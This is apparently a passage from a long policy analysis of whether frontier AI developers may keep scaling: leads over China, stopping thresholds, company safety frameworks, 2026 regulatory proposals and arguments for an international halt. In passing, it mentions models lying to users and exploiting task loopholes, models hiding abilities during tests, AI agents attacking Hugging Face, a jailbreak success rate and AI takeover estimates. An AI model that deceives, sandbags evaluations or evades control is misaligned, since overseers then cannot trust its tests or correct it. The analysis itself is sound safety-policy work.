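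Qian's criticism holds in a narrower form, because defenders have stated a lead they would like to have but have not committed themselves to one that would be sufficient. Aschenbrenner wrote of two years, Amodei named two years in 2025, and Anthropic named 12 to 24 months in 2026. Anthropic presents its range as what policy might be able to "lock in", and does not derive it from the time that any safety programme needs. It also does not promise that American companies will slow down at 12 or 24 months, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028.

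Qian thinks the missing number has a psychological cause. On general measures of AI capability, China has consistently trailed by months, yet many Americans still feel that it is about to win. She traces this to a bundle of beliefs about China's other strengths, many of which mistake resources or ambitions for capability:

- **Talent:** Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
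- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data:** Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, material.

If the required lead over China is based on fear, new evidence about models will not show that the lead is large enough, because people can always point to another Chinese strength when one proves exaggerated. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

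In *2028*, Anthropic says it dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest instead. That is probably realistic, but it means that a threshold defined by a lead over a rival has no end point unless the people who adopt it add one. Aschenbrenner at least says behaviour should change once America's victory is clear and it offers China terms. He doesn't say how anyone would recognise that point, or why China would believe the offer.

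### Ahead in what?

The debate educator Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei moves too quickly from a Chinese lead in AI to Chinese military domination. He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the better AI model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines as well as AI. Bauschard would count a lead as dangerous if, for example, China could use AI to attack American weapons systems and American defences could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

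Others doubt that frontier models are the right thing to measure. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that the decisive factor is the ability to deploy AI throughout the economy, and that China may already be years ahead in this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and trying to win by building them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. Scaling faster in response to such a strategy would strengthen America where it is already ahead.

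Anthropic partly agrees. It describes competition on four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, but ranks intelligence first because it expects models to drive the other changes. Mythos Preview supports that ranking for cyberattacks, which don't require manufacturing and where a head start of weeks could matter. It is weaker evidence for drones or general military power. The case for a lead is therefore strongest for a specific capability that a state can use quickly and an opponent cannot quickly counter.

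Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by treating AI as a force that might escape its makers when he writes about loss of control, but as an obedient tool of the state that built it when he writes about China. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too, and that he fears domination only if they avoid those risks. But the same condition applies to America, whose lead would give it a military advantage only if its companies solve alignment in time.

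### How much safety a lead would buy

Replying to an essay by Amodei, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% if Anthropic leads all other developers by three months, a case he regards as optimistic for Anthropic. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he doesn't expect anyone to have such a lead. His overall estimate of the chance of takeover is about 40%. These are one person's judgements, and Amodei evidently thinks the risk is much lower.

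Greenblatt's figure can be used in the opening section's comparison of risks. Suppose continuing to scale carries a 20% risk and the developer is certain to build the system first. If the rival is certain to build the system anyway, continuing is safer only if the rival's risk exceeds 20%. If the rival has an even chance of building it, the rival's risk must exceed 40%. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate can still defend scaling, but must show that the rival is very likely to succeed and considerably more dangerous.

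Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results in 2025, and that none disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a well-known jailbreak on a model from China's DeepSeek, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These results are relevant to misuse, especially since anyone can download many Chinese models and remove their safeguards. They are less relevant to loss of control, the risk in Greenblatt's estimate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were American.

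Even a large lead might give a country little extra time at the critical moment. A country with far more chips than its rival could devote as many as the rival does to capability and use the rest for safety. But Greenblatt points out that once AI has fully automated AI research, progress may be so fast that cutting the computing power used for it to a fifth or a tenth would delay it only moderately. He also shares Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. If either country can steal the other's models, it is unclear whether either can hold a meaningful lead, or whether the United States would need to keep scaling to avoid falling behind.

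The conduct condition requires the leader to use its lead for safety, as promised. Neither Aschenbrenner's plan nor Amodei's can work if companies slow down only until their commercial rivals object, or if the government regards slowing down as defeat. According to Common Dreams, Trump responded to the September proposals by saying that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. A government with that attitude might well welcome every measure that widens the lead and then decline to use any of it for safety.

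### The view from China

China's response to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the description of the proposed slowdown as a "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping himself. It also quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance. The accusation is self-interested but partly accurate, since Amodei does ask China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips.

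Chinese officials also have reason to ask what America would do with a commanding lead. Earlier in 2026 Amodei endorsed using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He would bar democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. Greenblatt objects that talk of using overwhelming power against autocracies encourages them to race harder and makes a mutually beneficial deal less likely. The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei himself considers the Chinese people the most likely victims of their government's AI, and calls it strange to treat repression inside China as a reason for America to develop new weapons.

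Defenders have two replies. The first is that a state which uses AI to repress people at home can export the same tools, and Anthropic says China's exports have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent. That harm is real but different from military attack, and a lead in frontier models would do little to stop the export of cheaper systems that are good enough for surveillance.

The other reply is that strength makes cooperation possible. Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, and Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it knows it cannot win. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that China had shown little interest in American safety proposals, and that only very convincing evidence of a danger to civilisation would change this. But by November 2026 he was applauding the White House for setting up a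 hotline with China to report AI incidents. The two governments set it up while the American lead was far shorter than 12 to 24 months. A hotline is a much smaller commitment than a shared limit on development, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's view, but it shows that some cooperation is possible without dominance. Greenblatt thinks that, with the political will, the two countries could verify and enforce even a mutual slowdown, for example by each destroying a large fraction of its computing power.

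### Influence from the front

Companies have their own version of the lead argument, which is that staying ahead of other companies gives them influence over how those companies behave. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or reputation. In recruitment, he asks candidates who join because of a particular practice at Anthropic to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

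Amodei insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, and that staying ahead makes everyone else move faster. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its competitors into both. This might be worthwhile if the best safety practices were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can also influence others from second place. Amodei concedes this, but thinks the effect is weaker.

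Soon after Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI promised to do the same, much as the theory predicts. Anthropic gave up little capability by making the commitment. But Alberto describes the two companies as jointly dominating the frontier at that time. The episode therefore shows what a leading company can achieve, but not how much less it would have achieved if it had been a few months behind. To justify further scaling, Anthropic would need to show that this difference in influence reduces risk by more than its own progress increases it. Amodei cites the company's record in support of its strategy, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead, but he doesn't estimate either effect.

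A single company cannot use the argument about China to justify its commercial race with other American companies. The American lead depends on the best American model, whichever company builds it. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose influence and revenue, but the country's lead over China would stay about the same. National security is a direct objection to slowing down only when all the leading American companies do so together.

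## Scaling until a stopping threshold is reached

Supporters of a stopping threshold argue that a developer can keep scaling while its models lack the abilities that would make catastrophe possible, provided it has decided beforehand what it will do when a model acquires them. This argument claims only that the developer may build its next model, whereas the presence of a close rival is a reason to build it quickly.

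### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require, and promises to delay deployment or development if its model acquires the capability before those safeguards are ready. In one of his examples, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard keeps ordinary users from getting that guidance.

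A stopping threshold restrains only the models that warrant restraint. A general pause would also halt harmless models, and it would start on a chosen date whatever the tests showed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 proposal for strict oversight of the most powerful systems, warned against applying the same standards to technology "far below this bar".

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), adds that early rules can target the wrong risks. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become able to help with biological weapons or to act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, and Amodei asked for binding tests once models posed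 clear risks to cybersecurity. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. But the dilemma is also a reason to act early, because a developer that waits until a danger is clearly defined may have little time left to respond.

Anyone who thinks the danger is remote will expect little delay from an if-then commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one executive sees a 5% chance that a model will reach the threshold within three years, which would delay the company by six months. The expected delay is then about nine days. A colleague who puts the chance at 80% expects a delay of nearly five months, but believes it would prevent a disaster. Both can sign the commitment, even though they could never agree on a date for a pause. The commitment also gives the company a commercial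 reason to build safeguards early, since a missing safeguard would hold up a product.

But their agreement may not last. The sceptical executive signed because the rule seemed unlikely ever to apply, and can still dispute the test, the wording or the need for the safeguard when a model approaches the threshold. By then there will be better evidence about the danger, but also much more money at stake.

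### From one company's promise to a common rule

A company that stops alone may simply hand the frontier to a competitor. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), therefore designed a scheme for all frontier developers:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
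4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when it meets stated safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop deploying the model and others like it, restrict access to similar models already in use, and withhold research that might help someone else reproduce the capability. Nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so participants would have to give up open-weight releases at the frontier.

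Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal duty. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might violate antitrust law. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The statement did not define "sufficiently", and Alaga and Schuett do not specify the threshold either. They want the threshold to be very high because pausing is so intrusive, but low enough to catch every model that could do severe harm.

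In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless it could adequately reduce them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments include no exception for a company with a rival close behind. But they are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so a signatory can change a threshold it finds inconvenient.

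### How the rule works inside three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same basic sequence in their safety frameworks. They name a capability, test for it, specify safeguards and decide whether to proceed. The table compares their approaches to biological and chemical weapons, using Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

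| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make such weapons | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Test | Capability tests, which feed into a published Risk Report | Automated tests, with deeper expert trials where needed | "Early warning" tests with an alert level |
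| Safeguard | Measures against misuse, and security against theft of the model | Sufficient safeguards before deployment, and stronger security | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and stronger security |
| Decision | Anthropic's leaders | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google DeepMind's internal governance bodies |

At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At the Critical level, the 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the clearest instruction to stop in the three frameworks, although OpenAI itself sets that standard.

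Anthropic's policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own obligations, which are mainly to publish a roadmap of safety goals and report regularly on risk. For some dangerous capabilities, the policy describes what all developers should do but does not commit Anthropic to doing it alone.

A threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose that danger begins at 100 on some scale of ability, that models gain three points a month, and that a company tests them every two months. A model just below the threshold at one test could be six points higher at the next. If the company stops training as soon as a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, it can set the threshold at 94. If it keeps training during the four months it needs to build safeguards, the model could gain another 12 points, so the threshold has to be 82. If AI then doubles the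 speed of its own development, these thresholds fall to 88 and 64. The margin a company needs therefore depends on whether it will really stop. Google DeepMind's alert levels are one way to build in such a margin.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how likely it is to cause a given harm. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung explain the difference in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). One risk threshold they suggest is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

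To see why the two can diverge, suppose that 50 people a year would try to use a model to make a weapon. Its safeguards fail to stop 10% of them, and one in 1,000 of those who get through succeeds because of the model's help. The added risk is:

50 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.005, or about 0.5% a year

If better safeguards let through only 1%, the added risk falls to 0.05%, even though the model's capability is the same. A company that accepts a risk of at most 0.1% a year could release the model with the better safeguards but not with the weaker ones.

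Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about risk, but harder to apply reliably. In the example, nobody knows how many people would try or how many would succeed. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, set capability thresholds accordingly, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. A company's limit covers only its own models, and ten companies that each added 0.1% risk a year would together add about 1%.

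The argument for scaling up to a stopping threshold therefore has a gap, because showing that no model has reached the threshold does not estimate the risk below it. Google DeepMind's wording already mixes capability levels with risk estimates by referring to expected harm, and Anthropic has moved further towards arguing about risk directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends eight claims about misalignment, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". The report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. That limitation matters most for a decision to scale, because the report assesses existing models and the danger may arise in the next one. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons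 since its previous report, so even a published threshold can change between assessments.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training" if scaling outran its ability to comply with its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old arrangement as a set of capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, backed by the commitment to pause.

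Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective from 24 February 2026, and replaced it with a narrower one. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy permits it to continue despite the same risk if a rival is close behind, and the promise no longer applies if a rival catches up during a delay. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 keeps an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

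OpenAI's 2025 framework instead allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI can therefore lower its requirements only after a rival has released such a system, not in anticipation of a release. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote more generally that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

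The company in the opening section has a model at a Critical level, unfinished safeguards and a rival three months behind. Under OpenAI's clause, the rival's progress alone would not excuse the company from the safeguards. Under Anthropic's clause, the answer depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether three months is a significant lead. If Anthropic decides it is not, reaching the capability threshold is no longer enough to make it stop, because it must also be far enough ahead of its rivals.

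Karnofsky had warned that responsible developers might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, which is the problem that leads companies to write such clauses. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that Karnofsky's formula does not explicitly promise that a company would pause alone, but thought it would be odd to read an exception for rivals into it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The comparison of risks in the opening section supports the executive's view if the rival is both very likely to build the dangerous system and much less careful.

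The defence is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get a recipe from one company's model, a second model that gives them the same recipe may add little danger. But each powerful system can fail in its own way, and a rival's uncontrolled system does not make another one harmless. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could in principle reflect this difference. However, several developers could each judge their own relaxation too small to matter, even if the combined effect was large.

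A developer that makes a weaker promise to stop should also set a lower threshold. In the earlier example, a company that keeps training after the alarm needs a margin of 18 points rather than six. A developer that makes its pause conditional on what its rivals do, but keeps its capability levels the same, has given up part of its safety margin.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Competitors may ignore a stopping threshold, so an obvious remedy is to bind them too. On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed a way to do so.

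Amodei wants legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

- Companies would assess a new model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
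- Every company would admit embedded evaluators, under a system modelled on bank supervision.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period targets full recursive self-improvement. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, and safety work could continue throughout. If a company trained a much more capable model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research about half the time, though older models could continue that work. The wait would slow capability research, but it is not a stopping threshold, because it ends after a fixed time whatever the company has found, unless a qualified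 agency extends it.

The fifth principle is a stopping threshold in the full sense. In September Amodei had also considered limits on the computing power companies use for capability research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh, a technology commentator, thinks this principle and the power to block training together come close to a "license to train". An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

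Amodei's proposal is stricter than some of Anthropic's lobbying. In his November essay, he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode about a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's system and would override significant parts of state law.

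OpenAI proposed common standards for the industry instead. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too much smarter than them. They would therefore limit how far superintelligence may surpass human ability, and raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would locate the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests.

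The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still reliably follow what a model is doing. This follows an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each step, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Monitorability is a sensible place to start because people who cannot monitor a model will also struggle to check most other claims about its safety. In a post reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman treats monitoring and alignment as the limits on progress for now, and leaves society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become.

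OpenAI's case for common standards draws on its own experience. In September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and asked other developers to commit to the same.

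Diario TI points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI's essay gives governments no specific role. Amodei does not specify the levels either, but he names a kind of body that could set them and gives it the power to refuse. His proposal therefore better addresses the problem of rivals within the United States. Neither proposal would bind a Chinese developer without an international agreement.

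### Who has to prove what?

A rule could let a developer keep scaling until someone shows that its model is dangerous, or make it stop until it shows that continuing is safe. Most threshold schemes combine the two rules. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers pause when there is evidence of danger and resume once there is evidence of safety. The companies' frameworks similarly call for more evidence once a model reaches a named level. The main dispute is therefore about models below that level, where developers rely on tests that have found nothing alarming.

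A clean test reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model is dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model is dangerous although it has passed is:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = about 2.2%

This is a large improvement on 10%, but a developer that builds five such models in succession, with the same independent risk each time, has about a 10% chance of building at least one dangerous model. It could follow its rule at every step and still impose a total risk that few people would accept. To defend scaling below the threshold, a developer needs an estimate of the cumulative risk as well as a series of passed tests.

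Häggström (2026) illustrates this objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* by comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down is not enough when the driver has no idea where the edge is, and that the only safe course is to stop now. Supporters of if-then commitments see the same uncertainty as a reason to keep testing as development continues.

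They can reply that nobody can prove a model is safe before it exists. Demanding such proof at every level would in effect ban even systems with modest dangers and large benefits. They can also ask for different amounts of evidence at different levels. A small step far below the dangerous level might need only routine tests, while a large step close to it would need a detailed safety case that outsiders have examined. This compromise is reasonable if developers can tell roughly how far away the danger is. If abilities can jump unexpectedly from one model to the next, the compromise is much less appealing and Häggström's comparison is more apt.

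Amodei's comparison of frontier models with aircraft supports putting the burden on developers, since an aircraft must pass tests to high safety standards before it can carry passengers. But a frontier model could cause widespread harm during testing or internal use, whereas an unsafe aircraft prototype mainly endangers its crew and the people beneath it. Requiring approval only before release may therefore be too late, and Amodei's principles would also let regulators block training and internal use.

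It also matters who judges the evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify them so that an unwilling company would find them hard to game. He notes that Anthropic, in addition to its main policy, has already written a framework to comply with California law, and he asks who would decide whether an assessment is good enough. Under the three companies' frameworks, their own leaders or internal bodies decide, so a developer can accept the burden of proving safety and still keep scaling whenever it finds its own argument convincing.

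## The view that no stated threshold justifies further scaling

A developer that judges its own evidence can usually find a reason to build the next model. Some critics think no target, lead or stopping level could justify building it, though for nearly opposite reasons. One group believes superintelligence would be too dangerous whoever built it first. Another distrusts claims about thresholds and races, because the people who make them profit from scaling or because talk of a race helps to start one. Some in this second group doubt that superintelligence is coming at all.

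### Too dangerous whoever builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the starkest version of this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a shorter text that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues the case in steps: AI progress will not stop at human level; a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones; and it would then be lethally dangerous, because it would surpass people in science, economics and war.

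MIRI expects these systems to have the wrong goals because of how developers make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains that an automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more in a model, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and that should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. If they fail with a superintelligence, they might not survive to try again.

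If this is right, a target threshold offers little safety. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. AI might likewise remain a "roughly human-level" safety researcher only very briefly. A lead over rivals also offers little safety. Suppose a careful developer has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 99% chance. By the opening section's comparison, continuing to scale is safer only if the rival is more than 96% likely to succeed even if the careful developer stops, and it lowers the risk by at most four percentage points.

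Scher and colleagues argue from a lower figure. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. More people could accept this version, but it does not defeat the lead argument by itself, because a rival may be both more dangerous and likely to succeed. Anyone who argues from the lower figure therefore also needs a way to stop the rival.

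Paul Christiano, who is not at MIRI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also gives a high estimate. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, testing and oversight can make the risk very small. MIRI's researchers could agree that choices matter but still object that nobody yet knows which choices would work for a superintelligence.

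### Driving in fog

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, argues that developers cannot tell how close they are to a catastrophe, and his argument doesn't depend on knowing how likely one is. He used the image of thick fog and a nearby precipice in a talk on 15 April 2026, five months before Amodei called for pacing, and posted the talk as *The fog is thick*. He at first compared pacing to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's November essay, he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure.

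Slowing down only postpones the fall if the driver can see nothing, but it matters a great deal if he can see a little way ahead, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 50 km/h needs about 31% of the braking distance it needs at 90 km/h, and a car at 85 km/h needs about 89%. The comparison therefore depends on whether developers would get a warning and could still stop when they got it.

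In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) doubts that tests can provide this warning, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and people went on discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after release. A capable model might also hide its abilities during a test, so the developer would have to trust the model before it could trust the result. These are good reasons to doubt a clean result, but an imperfect test still gives some warning. Christiano takes a middle position. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later.

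Häggström also calculates how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would buy. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. He also assumes that no progress happens during each wait. The delay is then:

6 × 14 = 84 days, or 12 weeks

Häggström's arithmetic is right, and on his assumptions the delay is at most 84 days. But people and older models can continue capability research during the wait. If they work at half the speed the new model would allow, each wait delays progress by seven days and the total falls to 42 days. At 80% of that speed, the total is about 17 days. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, and fewer generations would shorten the delay further.

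If the law required the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, the same calculation would give a much longer delay of 360 to 540 days over six waits, assuming no progress happened during them. So Häggström's figure is a strong criticism of what Anthropic has adopted alone, but a weaker one of what Amodei proposes for everybody. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's postponement of its next training run.

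### A proposed agreement to halt

Scher and colleagues have worked out how a halt might operate. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids steps towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI. Its main rule would limit the number of computing operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
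| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would forbid anyone from repeating that run. California's legal threshold for a frontier model is 100 times the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

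Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips by following supply chains, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. The United States and China could also run their own checks, because neither would trust the other's word.

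The agreement would also restrict research. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴, and nobody would have to report it. The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. The research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a few researchers with a good idea are much easier to hide than a data centre.

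Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and eventually other action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages.

A computing limit has a clear advantage over a capability threshold because inspectors can apply it before a model exists. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed American legislation that uses a capability threshold instead. According to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل يكون «الرجل الذي بقي» مفتاح إنقاذ العالم؟*, it would ban superintelligence, defined as a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. The definition is precise about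 the harm, but regulators would need to recognise such a system before it acted.

Scher and colleagues argue that waiting until models look more dangerous would make a halt harder. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. There would also be more chips in more places by then.

### Claims that pay the people who make them

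A reader can reject all of this and still distrust the developers' thresholds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he can revise them whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf also thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history.

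Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would correct this bias. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires their presence and regulators can impose large fines. Evaluators inside Anthropic would work beside staff who earn far more than most outside monitors. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the staff, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned the same, their pay would come from the investors whose company they were judging. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until Enron collapsed.

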